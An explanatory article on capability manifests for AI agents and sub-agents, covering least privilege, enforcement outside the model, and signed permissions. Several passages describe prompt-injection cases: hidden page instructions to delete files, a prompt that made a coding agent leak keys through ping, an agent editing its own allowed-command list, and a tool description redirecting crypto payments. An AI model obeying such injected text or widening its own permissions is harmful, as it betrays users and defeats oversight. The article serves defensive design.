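# Capability manifests for AI agents and sub-agents: how permitted resources are declared, enforced and widened

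## What is a capability manifest, and why would a sub-agent need one?

A capability manifest is a machine-readable list of the files, network hosts, tools and credentials that an AI agent may use. Software outside the agent's language model checks each access against the list and refuses anything not on it. Operating systems have restricted programs in comparable ways for decades. Agents raise the same issue because they edit files, run commands and log in to services on a person's behalf. An agent can also start sub-agents, each of which needs some rights but seldom all the rights of the agent that started it.

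### How an agent acts

An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) describes this loop. The software assembles a context, which holds the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), a list of available tools such as web search or a command shell, and the user's request. The model takes in the whole context and produces text that is either a final answer or a tool call, a request to run one tool with particular arguments. If it is a tool call, the software runs the tool, appends the result to the context and runs the model again, until the model produces a final answer.

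The model only proposes actions, such as opening a file or sending a message, and a conventional program carries them out. A check can run between the two steps.

### What a sub-agent inherits

A sub-agent is an agent started by another agent, its parent, to do part of a task. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a manual page for the company's coding agent Claude Code, recommends one when a side task would flood the main conversation with search results or logs that nobody will need again. The sub-agent works in its own context, and only its final message returns to the parent. Several can run at the same time, and a simple job can go to a cheaper model. Anthropic also cites security, since a developer can limit the tools each sub-agent may use.

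Somebody has to set that limit, though. According to Anthropic's August 2025 manual, the list of tools in a sub-agent's configuration was optional, and a sub-agent without one inherited every tool of the main conversation, including tools from outside servers reached through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. In the 2026 manual, Anthropic denies the built-in planning sub-agent the tools for writing and editing files but gives the built-in general-purpose sub-agent every tool available to sub-agents.

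The operating system beneath the tools can usually identify only which user started a program. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), a source-code audit of agents such as OpenClaw that people install on their own machines, describes programs that run with the full privileges of whoever launches them and have no internal privilege boundary. A sub-agent within such a program can reach whatever the user can reach, including projects unrelated to the task. Starting sub-agents can therefore replicate authority instead of separating it, as *AuthorityLens* (2026) observes, so five agents on one job may all hold the same rights.

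### An example: repairing a failing test

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to repair a failing test. The agent may read the directories /work/shop and /work/common, and may write in /work/shop/src, which holds the program's code, and in /work/shop/tests. It starts a sub-agent to write new tests. The sub-agent may read /work/shop and write only in /work/shop/tests.

| | /work/shop/src | /work/shop/tests | Rest of /work/shop | /work/common | /work/billing |
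|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | read, write | read, write | read | read | no access |
| Test-writing sub-agent | read | read, write | read | no access | no access |

The second row is narrower because a test writer that could also edit the program's code might make a test pass by changing the code being tested.

Partway through the task, the sub-agent needs /work/common/schema.json, which only its parent may read. Later it needs /work/billing/api.yaml, which neither agent may read. Nobody foresaw either need at the start.

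### Least privilege and ambient authority

The table follows the rule of least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, says that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their first reason was that the rule limits the damage from an accident or error, so it is useful even when nobody is malicious. It also shortens the investigation afterwards, because anyone who finds a wrong value in the billing directory can rule out both of these agents.

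The same tutorial explains why a manifest lists permissions rather than prohibitions. A mistake in a list of permissions tends to block something legitimate, which people notice quickly, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to allow something that should be blocked, which may go unnoticed in normal use. Saltzer and Schroeder called the safer approach "fail-safe defaults".

Ordinary programs mostly run instead with what *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls ambient authority, which is authority that a program exercises without selecting it. When a program on a Unix system opens a file, it supplies the file's name but no credential, and the system allows or refuses the request based on the account the program runs under. If the test-writing sub-agent runs under the developer's account, and that account can read /work/billing, the sub-agent can read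 it too, although nobody decided that it should.

### Access-control lists, capabilities and the confused deputy

The two classic ways to record who may do what are access-control lists and capabilities. An access-control list stays with the resource and names its permitted users, so the list for /work/common would include the main agent. A capability stays with the user. Saltzer and Schroeder define it as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to the object it names. The main agent would hold a ticket for /work/common, but the sub-agent would not. In the table above, each column is an access-control list and each row is an agent's set of capabilities.

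Miller and colleagues argue that access-control lists and capabilities are not two ways of storing the same facts. A list on a resource has to refer to its users by name, and somebody has to keep the names current. Administrators therefore stick to names that rarely change, such as employee accounts. As of 2003, Miller and colleagues knew of no access-control-list system that treated each running process as a separate user. Capabilities belong to the running program, so programs can constantly appear and disappear without causing problems. Sub-agents do this, which is a good argument for describing their rights row by row.

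A capability manifest does describe them row by row, with "capability" meaning a right to perform named operations on a named resource. But it is less like the ticket, because in the simplest arrangement holding the manifest doesn't grant access, and a separate program has to check each access against it.

The standard example in the older literature of what goes wrong without capabilities comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*. It describes a compiler (a program that translates source code) at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics, and users could name a file to receive its debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The user had no right to write there, but the compiler did. The compiler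 had authority from both the user and its own installation, with no way to specify which to use for which file. Hardy's remedy was to have the user hand over a capability for the output file, since a user without rights to the billing file would have had none to hand over.

A parent agent can end up in the compiler's position. Suppose the test-writing sub-agent cannot write in /work/shop/src and asks its parent to make a change there. If the parent does so without checking whether the user's task calls for it, the sub-agent's narrow permissions have done very little to protect that directory.

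### Prompt injection

An agent is also an unusually easy deputy to confuse, because anyone whose text reaches its context can try. Prompt injection means placing instructions in material that an agent is supposed to treat as data. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a user asks for a summary of recent news, the search tool returns a page with a hidden instruction to delete all files, and the agent runs the shell command that deletes them. They trace the problem to the lack of separation between instructions and data. A processor can mark a region of memory as data and block its execution, but a model derives its next action from both the user's request and the attacker's page. An attacker may not need to address instructions to the agent at all. If a user asks an agent to find and follow a program's installation guide, the agent can find a fake one with malicious commands among the steps.

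*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) collects eleven attacks on real agent products. In one, a prompt in a code file led Claude Code to read secret keys from a configuration file and send them to the attacker inside the address of a ping command, a routine network test. Claude Code required human approval for many commands that could send data out, but mistakenly let ping run without it. In another, an injected prompt made the coding agent Amp edit the settings file that listed the commands it could run automatically. Because Amp could rewrite the list, the list did little to limit it.

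Telling the sub-agent in its system prompt to write only in /work/shop/tests would not reliably prevent writes elsewhere. The instruction enters the same context as everything else and only changes how likely the model is to propose a forbidden write. Kim and colleagues note that attackers can bypass both such instructions and extra training. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine a guard that correctly denies unauthorized access 99% of the time and point out that an attacker can exploit the remaining 1%. Search techniques can find inputs that look harmless and get past a model. An access control has to refuse the forbidden write whatever text the model has read, so it has to run outside the model.

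*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) calls for explicit constraints of this kind. In its example, which is close to the running example, permission to fix a failing test should not include write access to the pipeline, the automated system that builds and releases the software. The paper also cautions that nobody has tested how well the proposed separation designs and runtime checks work in software repositories, where documentation often contains real commands.

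Some evidence suggests that splitting an agent into parts with different privileges helps. Kim and colleagues built a system that sends untrusted material to a separate agent with restricted privileges, keeps that material out of the trusted agent's context, and checks before untrusted data can influence a sensitive operation. They scored how often an agent was useful while withstanding attack. On AgentDojo, a set of tool-using tasks with attacks, the score rose from 27.84% for an ordinary agent to 55.67% for their system, and on a set of operating-system tasks it rose from 2.63% to 67.79%. No attack on their system succeeded in either set. The designers ran these tests themselves and tested the three mechanisms together, so it is hard to tell how much the restricted privileges contributed.

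A manifest does not prevent prompt injection or stop an attacker from misusing the rights it lists. An attacker who steers the test-writing sub-agent can still make it write a malicious test. Because a test is a program, it runs with the rights of whoever runs it.

### Why least privilege is harder for agents

The designer of a phone app knows what the app is for. Christodorescu and colleagues compare agents with Android apps, where the developer chooses from a fixed set of permissions, the user sees them at installation, and an analyst can read the code to check whether the app needs them. An agent has no such fixed program. The same coding agent may repair a test and later draft release notes, so the right permissions become known only once somebody states the task.

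Their example is an instruction to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for managing software projects. In GitLab, the agent only needs to open that issue and write in its comment box. Then the user asks for a summary of the same issue. The system could clear the agent's context and work out new permissions from scratch, which is safe but throws away the agent's work. Or it could adjust the permissions while the context contains text from strangers, which might influence the adjustment.

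Users can rarely write the policy themselves. Kim and colleagues assume a user who is not a security expert and may not recognise an unsafe tool call. Saltzer and Schroeder had already warned that people make errors when they must translate their protection needs into a radically different specification language. Users don't have to write a policy if the agent asks for approval at each step, but *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Perhaps nearly all of those requests were fine, but the approval rate would also be high if users had stopped reading the prompts.

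Broad access is also the convenient starting point. In an example from the same paper, a coding assistant that connects to the code-hosting service GitHub with an older type of access token gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the user can access. Models also don't reliably choose the less privileged tool. The paper cites a test over 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents picked a tool with more privileges than the task required in more than 30% of cases.

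Letting the parent agent decide is no safer. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) cites one benchmark in which coding agents both overestimated and underestimated the permissions a task needed, and another in which models tended to give sub-agents too much access to the workspace.

A manifest has to be precise at several levels. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes the tools an agent can see, the arguments it may pass to them, the data that comes back and the authority a sub-agent receives. In the running example, a list of tool names would not be enough, because both agents need a tool that writes files but may use it in different directories.

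The list may also turn out to be wrong partway through. Saltzer and Schroeder thought that provisions for changing access during use mattered at least as much as the initial specification. The schema file is easier for the sub-agent to get access to, because its parent already has the right to read it and might pass that right on. Neither agent has any right to /work/billing/api.yaml, so that request has to go to whoever owns the billing files.

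## What does a manifest declare, and who writes it?

The two agents repairing the failing test would each have their own manifest. In a simplified format, similar to the one in Scarab's *Agent Manifests*, the documentation of a runtime that starts agents in restricted environments, the main agent's manifest could look like this:

```yaml
name:        shop-repair
version:     1.0.0
read:        [/work/shop/**, /work/common/**]
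write:       [/work/shop/src/**, /work/shop/tests/**]
run:         [pytest]
hosts:       [packages.example.com:443]
credentials: [package-token]
sub_agents:  [shop-test-writer]
max_minutes: 60
expires:     2026-10-07T18:00:00Z
```

The test-writing sub-agent's manifest has the same fields but shorter lists:

```yaml
name:        shop-test-writer
version:     1.0.0
read:        [/work/shop/**]
write:       [/work/shop/tests/**]
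run:         [pytest]
hosts:       []
credentials: []
sub_agents:  []
max_minutes: 20
expires:     2026-10-07T18:00:00Z
```

### What the fields mean

The name and version identify the manifest, so that a log can record which rules applied to each access. A signature is needed to prove who wrote the file and that nobody has changed it since.

`read`, `write` and `run` are operations, and each has a list of resource paths, the names that identify resources in a manifest. Because reading and writing have separate lists, the sub-agent can read the program's code without being able to change it. `run` is the riskiest of the three, because an agent that can write tests and run pytest, a program that runs tests, can in effect run any code. The limits on files and hosts therefore have to apply to pytest and everything pytest starts, as well as to the agent's own tools.

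`hosts` lists the network addresses an agent may contact. The main agent can download libraries from one package server, and the sub-agent has no network access. `credentials` gives the name of a secret but not the secret itself. In Scarab, a rule for a credential can also specify which tool may use it, with which host, until when and how many times. An agent that received the secret as text could try it anywhere.

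The `sub_agents` field lists the manifests under which an agent may start other agents. The test writer's list is empty because it might otherwise get around its lack of network access by starting a sub-agent that has it. The last two fields are a time budget, which limits the waste from an agent stuck in a loop, and an expiry time, which prevents a forgotten manifest from staying valid for months. Scarab can also cap memory, processor share and open files.

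A manifest can be valid and still allow too much. Scarab's validation command checks that the required fields are present, the capabilities are readable and the network settings are consistent. One of Scarab's own examples, an agent that summarises renewable-energy news, has unrestricted network access.

### Default deny, patterns and resolved files

Neither manifest lists /work/billing, so neither agent can use it. This rule is called default deny, and it should also apply when a whole field is missing. In 2025, Claude Code did the opposite for its sub-agents, where omitting the optional tool list allowed tools by default.

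In the file patterns, `**` conventionally matches files at any depth, while a single `*` matches only files within one directory. The pattern `/work/shop/*` matches `/work/shop/README` but not `/work/shop/src/cart.py`. Patterns are hard to avoid here because the sub-agent will create test files whose names nobody knows yet. But they also match other files added later, such as a list of passwords somebody saves in `/work/shop`.

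A rule also has to apply to the file the operating system will actually open, and comparing the text of a path with a pattern doesn't guarantee this. The path `/work/shop/tests/../../billing/api.yaml` starts with a permitted directory, but each `..` moves up one level, so it leads to `/work/billing/api.yaml`. A symbolic link, which is a file that redirects to another location, is harder to spot because nothing in its name has to look wrong. The sub-agent could create a link called `/work/shop/tests/api.yaml` that points to the billing file.

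The enforcement software therefore has to resolve every `..` and every link before it compares the path with the manifest. It also has to open the same file it checked, because another process could change the link between the check and the opening. A more reliable approach is to give the agent's process a view of the disk in which /work/billing doesn't exist, so a link to it can't be followed.

### Turning "read files" into a particular directory

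The research system *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) applies manifests to MCP servers, the programs that supply agents with tools. Many of these servers run on the user's computer with all of the user's permissions.

Manifests from different developers need a common vocabulary. To build one, the designers searched the literature on agent applications, kept 11 papers and extracted 16 uses, such as customer support and security monitoring. They broke each use down into technical actions and matched each action to the closest Android permission, such as INTERNET for retrieving a web page.

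MCP servers mostly run on desktop computers, so the designers then compared the list with macOS's permission system. They dropped capabilities tied to phone hardware, such as body sensors, and merged near-duplicates, such as precise and approximate location. They also added capabilities for environment variables (settings that a program receives when it starts, often including secret keys), process management and the clipboard. The final list covers files, the system, the network, peripherals such as cameras, and a few others. That is fairly detailed by current standards. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes fine-grained control as uncommon and cites IronClaw, an agent runtime with only four permissions.

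The developer of a file server can't know which directories its users will want to open. An AgentBound manifest therefore contains a short description and a list of general capabilities, such as `mcp.ac.filesystem.read`, and the user approves specific resources later. Bühler and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes documentation for a code repository, using one server for files and another for web pages. On the first run, AgentBound prompts the user to approve read access to the code directory, write access to the README file and the exact web address where the agent may look for more documentation.

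The manifest sets a ceiling on what the server can receive, and the user's choices within it determine the grant, which is what the server holds during the run. If the agent requests access to environment variables for a server whose manifest doesn't include them, AgentBound aborts the run. A developer can write fixed details into the manifest, such as the only web address a server ever contacts, but details that change, such as the current project's directory, need consent every time. This lets the person who knows the answer decide, but it adds prompts, and a user who approves nearly everything won't narrow the access much.

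Enforcement doesn't depend on the model. AgentBound runs each server in a Docker container, an isolated environment with its own view of files and network, and the server starts with no privileges. Approved directories appear inside the container, read-only where the user allowed only reading. The container receives only the environment variables on its list. AgentBound looks up the IP addresses of the approved hosts, adds them to the rules of the Linux firewall iptables and blocks all other traffic. It adds little delay once a server is running.

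AgentBound's firewall rules use IP addresses instead of host names, so they could admit a second site at the same address or block an approved host whose address changes during the run. AgentBound also installs each server's software before it restricts network access, so a malicious installation script might send data out first. The AgentBound paper describes only all-or-nothing access to cameras and microphones.

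A more basic difficulty for the running example is that the manifest belongs to the tool server, not the agent. If both agents used the same file server, both could write in /work/shop/src. To have narrower access, the sub-agent would need its own copy of the server, limited to fewer directories. AgentBound would have no control over file tools that are built into the agent rather than supplied by an MCP server.

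### How accurate are generated manifests?

Existing servers don't come with these manifests, so Bühler and colleagues tested whether language models could write them. They took the 300 servers with the most GitHub stars from PulseMCP, a directory of about 6,000, and could download 296 of them. GPT-5 mini read each server's code and documentation and produced five drafts, which GPT-5 combined into one. This cost $99.25 in total, including a second round with Android's full permission list for comparison.

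Outgoing network access appeared in 83.1% of the resulting manifests, reading environment variables in 79.6%, reading files in 74.1% and writing files in 49.3%. When most servers need the same few capabilities, listing those capabilities does little to distinguish a safe server from a dangerous one, so most of the protection has to come from restricting which hosts, variables and directories each server can access.

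The researchers then posted the manifests for 96 of the most popular servers as public issues and asked the developers to check them. The developers of only 25 servers replied, accepting 17 manifests and rejecting 4, with the other 4 still under discussion. The reported accuracy of 80.9% is therefore 17 out of 21, which excludes the 4 undecided manifests and the 71 whose developers did not reply. The developers saw only the general capabilities, so their answers don't show whether anyone would choose the right directories and hosts.

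The corrections the paper describes were about excessive access, and no developer reported a missing capability. One developer wanted the server limited to the environment variables it used, which AgentBound would determine at run time. Another pointed out that a server with permission to read files only contacted online services.

A closer check found mostly the opposite error, missing capabilities. Two of the researchers wrote manifests by hand for 48 of the 96 servers, taking about 20 minutes per server, and compared them with the generated ones. Of 29 disagreements, 23 were capabilities the model had left out and 6 were capabilities it had added. The worst manifest, for a server called Clerk, lacked four capabilities. The developers may have overlooked such omissions, or those with incomplete manifests may not have replied.

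Bühler and colleagues found about 96% agreement between generated and handwritten manifests over 816 decisions (17 capabilities for each of 48 servers). Many of those decisions were easy because, for example, few servers need a microphone. Twenty of the 48 generated manifests differed from the handwritten version, which is a more useful figure for someone deciding whether to review one. The two researchers each handled a different half of the servers, so the study can't show how often two people would write the same manifest.

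A reviewer with little time should probably look for excess first, since users will notice a missing capability when a feature breaks.

### Which attacks does a manifest contain?

Bühler and colleagues first wrote a malicious server that tried to steal an SSH key, a file that lets its holder log in to other machines. Without restrictions, the server read the key and sent it out. When they blocked its network access, it could still read the key but not send it. When they also restricted its access to the file, it couldn't read the key. They then tested 14 servers from two public collections.

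| Servers | What they did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Google Maps and weather servers | switched to an attacker's network address | contained |
| Six servers from a security challenge | tried to use files, commands or addresses outside their manifests | contained |
| Time server | told the model to redirect cryptocurrency payments made with another server | not contained |
| WeChat server | let attackers insert commands into its database queries | not contained |
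| Three servers from the same challenge | manipulated the model or exploited a flaw without touching system resources | not contained |
| One server from the same challenge | combined several attacks | partly contained |

The attacks that got through used only permitted access. For example, the time server's tool description included an instruction for the model to send any cryptocurrency transfer through a particular address. The time server did nothing forbidden, and the payment server contacted a permitted host. Only the recipient changed, and a list of permitted hosts doesn't restrict recipients.

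Permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) demonstrates this with an agent that had permission to read conversation history and to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. An injected instruction could make the agent send what it had read to a recipient the attacker chose, without the user's authorisation.

The AgentBound tests show what a good manifest can stop. The researchers wrote the manifests by hand or checked the generated ones, and a tester who knew the purpose of the experiment approved the run-time permissions. A hurried user might approve access to the whole home directory, which usually contains their SSH key.

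### Developer, operator or model

AgentBound expects the tool's developer to write or at least review the manifest. The developer knows the code best, but how carefully developers declare what it needs seems to depend on whether anything enforces the declaration.

An agent skill can list allowed tools without limiting the agent to them, as a capability manifest would. A skill is a folder with written instructions, in a file called SKILL.md, and sometimes scripts, which an agent loads to learn a procedure. Agent Skills' *Specification* has an optional and experimental field called `allowed-tools`, for tools that are "pre-approved to run". Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Maliciousness* that the field removes confirmation prompts for the listed tools, and that in at least one major agent every other tool remains available. A skill that lists only a file-reading tool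 may still get the agent to use the command shell.

Pandey and colleagues examined 6,309 skills from two marketplaces, ClawHub and skillsmp. Of the 6,061 with readable headers, only 770 declared any tools, and 59% of those declared less than they could do. Such incomplete declarations were much more common on ClawHub (88%) than on skillsmp (31%), even though ClawHub's developers declared tools about twice as often. These figures rest on a language model's analysis of each skill's files, and the sample excluded the most popular and least used skills.

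Earlier studies of Android apps and browser extensions found the reverse, with developers asking for more permissions than they needed. Pandey and colleagues attribute the difference to enforcement. An app that requested too little would break, whereas a skill still works if its list omits a tool it uses. If a runtime started enforcing `allowed-tools`, many skills would stop working, and their developers might well respond by asking for everything.

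The operator, the person or company running the agent, knows things the developer can't, such as which directories hold customer data and which accounts the agent will use. An operator can also set one limit for all tools. But few operators will read every tool's source code and reread it after each update.

Developers and operators can share the work. *SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) combines a manifest from the skill's developer with default rules for the workspace and approvals from the user. Each entry has one of three effects (allow, ask for confirmation, or deny) and can carry conditions, such as an expiry time or a restriction to files in the workspace. The system denies anything that no entry authorises.

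Pan and colleagues tested it on SkillInject, a set of skills with hidden malicious instructions. The success rate of instructions that blended in with their surroundings fell from 35.3% to 20.7%, and that of obvious ones from 36.7% to 18.0%. About one attack in five still worked, which is a lot for an access control. They conclude from the errors that some high-risk permissions were too coarse and needed lists of specific permitted uses.

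A third possible author is a model that reads the user's request. This model has a description of the task, though it may not have access to the tool's code or the company's rules. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes PAuth, a system that derives permissions from the wording of a request. The survey also warns that requests can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated request can lead to broader permissions than the user intended.

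The task matters because the same action can be right for one request and wrong for another. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill called deep-work, which records working sessions and charts them. A user who asks for last week's chart needs the skill to read some local records. The skill also tells the agent to collect network settings and command history and to send the report to somebody on Telegram, a messaging service. Sending a report would be fine if the user had asked for that, so a fixed list of permitted operations would either allow too much for the chart request or too little for a request to send the report.

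Wu and colleagues turn this into a definition. A sensitive action is over-privileged for a given request if the request doesn't authorise it or if the task doesn't need it:

over-privileged(*a*, *p*) = sensitive(*a*) ∧ (¬authorised(*a*, *p*) ∨ unnecessary(*a*, *p*))

Here *a* is the action and *p* the user's request. Their system, SkillScope, first maps the actions in a skill's instructions and scripts and flags those that don't seem to fit the skill's declared purpose. It then generates requests that would lead to each suspicious action and runs the skill twice for each request, once as written and once with the action removed. A language model judges whether the request authorised the action. It also judges whether the second run still did the essential steps and met the user's goal, in which case the action was unnecessary.

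In a test on 200 hand-labelled skills, SkillScope found 95 of the 100 that were over-privileged and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 100. It then confirmed over-privileged actions in 6,590 of 68,312 skills from public marketplaces, or nearly 10%. The excess came at least partly from the written instructions in 5,541 of these skills and at least partly from scripts in 1,498. Someone who wrote manifests by looking only at scripts would therefore miss the excess in most of these skills.

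SkillScope can also rewrite a skill so that an excessive action happens only when the request calls for it. In tests on the 95 skills it had found, over-privileged actions occurred in 54 cases, down from 472. All 249 legitimate tasks still worked, compared with 144 when the researchers removed the actions entirely. This is good evidence for basing restrictions on the task. But SkillScope writes part of the restriction into SKILL.md as an instruction, and the agent's model decides whether the condition holds. In some of the remaining cases, the agent missed the restriction among the surrounding text. The rewritten skills are better declarations but still need an enforcement point outside the model.

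A model seems safest as the last of the three authors. If the developer's manifest and the operator's rules set the ceiling, a model that reads the request can choose a smaller grant within it. A grant that is too large still can't exceed the ceiling, and somebody can correct a denial caused by one that is too small. The model should also choose the grant before the agent has read any web pages or files from strangers.

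### When the owner of the resource writes the rules

Many websites now block all automated visitors because they can't tell a useful agent from a harmful one. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that sites publish rules for agents in a file called agent-permissions.json. The file is modelled on robots.txt, which sites have used since 1994 to tell search engines which pages they may visit.

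The first part of the file contains rules, each of which names an action, the page element it applies to and whether the site allows it, sometimes with a condition. A site might let agents click the "Post" button up to ten times an hour, require human confirmation before they follow links, and forbid them to click certain elements. A second part has guidelines in ordinary language, for example that an agent must not send direct messages to users. A third can point agents to an API that they should use instead of the page.

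Marro and colleagues left enforcement out of the standard because small sites couldn't afford the infrastructure, a standard that covers only permissions is easier to keep stable, and enforcement methods will keep changing. Their precedent, robots.txt, is only partly encouraging. The major search engines have mostly respected it, but companies that want as much data as possible have often ignored it.

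An agent's developer can still enforce some of these rules. Marro and colleagues wrote a software library that lets an agent's browser check the rules for page elements before each click, so the browser can refuse a forbidden click whatever the model proposes. The guidelines, however, go into the model's context, and the model may fail to follow them. A hostile site could also use them for prompt injection, so the agent's software has to treat the file as untrusted text. The software can safely let the file remove an agent's permissions, but it should not let the file add any.

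## What does signing a manifest prove?

The limits in the test writer's manifest would offer little protection if an agent or an attacker could edit them, as the coding agent Amp could edit its own command list. A digital signature makes such a change detectable. The signer has two linked keys and uses the private key, which is kept secret, to produce a signature for a specific file. Anyone can use the public key to check that the signature was made with that private key for exactly that file. If one character of the file changes, the check fails, and nobody can feasibly make a new valid signature without the private key.

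### Signing and checking the example

The test writer's manifest needs two more fields before the operator signs it:

```yaml
issuer: shop-operations
code:   sha256:9c41...e07b
```

The first names the signer. The second uses a hash to identify the software that may run under the manifest, here a container image with the sub-agent's program and libraries. The hash is a short fingerprint that a standard function computes from the image's bytes, so a changed image has a different hash.

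The steps below use the formats from *Agent Route Origin Authorization (AgentROA)* (Michalak, 2026), a proposal for signed agent permissions. They add a comparison of the code, which AgentROA lacks.

1. The operator converts the manifest to a standard form of JSON, a text format for data. The standard fixes the order of the fields and the spacing, because two files with the same content but different spacing would have different hashes.
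2. The signing program hashes those bytes.
3. It computes a signature from the hash and the private key, and attaches the signature to the manifest. A signature can't cover itself, so the signed bytes leave out the signature field.
4. At launch, the runtime looks up the issuer's public key in its own list of trusted issuers. It must not take the key from the manifest, where an attacker could have put a different one.
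5. The runtime rebuilds the standard form and checks the signature.
6. It hashes the container image and compares the result with the `code` field.
7. It checks that the manifest hasn't expired.
8. If any check fails, the runtime refuses to start the sub-agent. Otherwise, it starts the same copy of the image that it hashed.

A check at launch does not cover what happens later. A session that starts at 17:55 could run past the 18:00 expiry unless something checks the time again. AgentROA checks it at every request.

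The hash identifies the sub-agent's program but not the language model it uses, which may run on another company's computers. It also can't cover tests that the sub-agent has yet to write and run. *Agent Delegation Receipts* (Nelson, 2026) proposes adding a cryptographic measurement of the model to the signed permissions and stopping execution if the operator substitutes a different model. Users have no copy of a model that a company serves over the internet, so they would have to rely on that company's measurement.

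### A valid signature on a bad manifest

When every check passes, the runtime knows that someone with the shop-operations key issued these limits for this image, and that nobody has altered them since. It doesn't know whether the limits are sensible. Suppose the operator was trying to get rid of a permission error late in the day and signed this:

```yaml
name:        shop-test-writer
version:     1.0.1
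issuer:      shop-operations
code:        sha256:9c41...e07b
read:        [/**]
write:       [/**]
run:         ["*"]
hosts:       ["*"]
credentials: ["*"]
expires:     2036-10-07T18:00:00Z
```

The signature is valid, the issuer is on the trusted list, the image matches and the manifest doesn't expire for ten years, so the runtime starts a test-writing agent that can read the billing files and send them anywhere. The signature also makes the manifest harder to fix, because a colleague who narrows it invalidates the signature and has to ask the operator for a new one. An investigator can at least use the signature to find out whom to ask.

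A manifest can also become too broad after somebody has signed it. AgentROA lets an issuer use a wildcard to permit every tool on an MCP server, and the enforcement software expands the wildcard to whatever tools the server currently advertises. If the server's developer adds a tool that deletes repositories, the agent is allowed to use it. The signature remains valid because the signed text hasn't changed.

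A matching code hash shows that the image is the one the issuer named, but that image may already have contained bugs or malicious code. The developer of the malicious time server in the AgentBound tests could have signed its tool description, including the payment instructions. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still recommends that agents verify signed manifests before they load a tool's description into the model's context, because a poisoned description can do damage as soon as the model reads it. A check at that point can reject a description that someone altered on the way or that came from an unknown publisher. The paper reviews 50 papers, and only one of the 12 defence systems it compares deals with where a tool came from. It lists a common format for capability manifests among the standards still to be written.

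A signature also doesn't enforce anything. An agent could carry a validly signed manifest while its tools run with all the permissions of the developer's account. The signature still verifies if the issuer withdraws the manifest before its expiry date, so the runtime needs another way to check for withdrawal.

### Can later stages only narrow the limits?

One response to the overly broad manifest is to prevent anyone from setting the limits alone. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a design for trust between agents from different organisations, divides the decision into four stages. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a design for an operating system for agents, uses the same scheme.

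| Stage | Decision | Signature on the resulting set |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Declares the most the agent may ever do | Developer's |
| Operator | Selects some or all of that | None |
| Registry | Checks that the selection lies within the declaration | Registry's |
| Runtime | Narrows the selection for one session | Local security software's |

The registry works like the certificate authorities that vouch for websites. It issues each agent an identity card with the agent's name, public key and maximum permissions. The operator logs in through an identity service, such as Google's or GitHub's, instead of signing the selected permissions, and the registry records who made the request. The registry also checks the hash of the agent's code when it issues the card. The runtime would need to repeat this check at launch to detect later changes to the code.

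In symbols, where ⊆ means "is contained in", the scheme requires

*S*(session) ⊆ *S*(max) ⊆ *S*(declared).

When two agents A and B work together, the session gets only the permissions that both agents have and that B's own policy allows:

*S*(session) = *S*(policy) ∩ *S*(max, A) ∩ *S*(max, B).

Zou and colleagues conclude that a misconfigured policy can deny legitimate access but "can never grant unauthorized capabilities". This is true for some mistakes. Suppose the registry has signed permissions to, at most, read /work/shop and write in /work/shop/tests, and an administrator later edits the runtime policy to allow everything. The intersection of the two still contains only the signed permissions. This protection is useful because people probably edit runtime policies more often than anything else in the scheme.

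Now suppose the mistake happens earlier. The developer of a general coding agent declares reading and writing anywhere under /work, to suit all its customers. The operator means to select /work/shop/tests but types /work. The registry confirms that /work is within the declaration and signs. The test writer can now change the billing files, and every signature is valid. The claim is true only if "unauthorized" means "outside what the developer declared", and the developer never considered whether the test writer should have access to billing.

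Developers also have a reason to declare too much. If they leave out a permission that a customer needs, nobody further along can add it, and the customer has to wait for a new declaration. An attacker who steals the operator's login could then request everything up to the developer's maximum. The scheme therefore limits what a mistake can grant to whatever the last correct decision before it allowed.

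InterSAGE's example permissions are also broad classes, such as `fs.read` for reading files, so signing a set of them can't confine the test writer to the tests directory. AgentKernel checks a list of permitted paths and network addresses before each tool runs, but this protection comes from the runtime's list rather than the signed set.

The same six researchers at the DeepKernel Lab wrote both InterSAGE and AgentKernel, so AgentKernel does not provide independent support for InterSAGE. Neither paper reports a working system with measurements. InterSAGE is a position paper that leaves formal proofs, speed tests, implementation details and simulated attacks to later work. Zou and colleagues also defer the formal proofs for AgentKernel, and they describe no test to support their statement that its rule checks take less than a millisecond. The tables in both papers that rate the new design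 above its rivals are the designers' own assessments. AgentKernel's guarantees also assume that nobody has stolen the registry's key and that the agent cannot reach its tools, storage or model without going through the security software. Zou and colleagues say that a guarantee no longer holds if an assumption it depends on is broken.

### AgentROA's envelopes and receipts

AgentROA signs a separate set of permissions for each session. It is based on a safeguard in internet routing, where a signed record specifies which network may announce a block of addresses, and routers can ignore announcements that don't match.

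At the start of a session, a policy engine run by the agent's operator issues an "envelope", a signed JSON file containing the identity of the agent and the session, the permitted tools, an expiry time, an optional spending limit and the hash of the operator's current policy document. The agent presents the envelope with every request. A gateway, running in a separate process between the agent and its tools, checks the signature, the expiry time and whether the requested tool is on the list. It also compares the policy hash with the hash of the current policy, so updating the policy invalidates every envelope issued under the old one.

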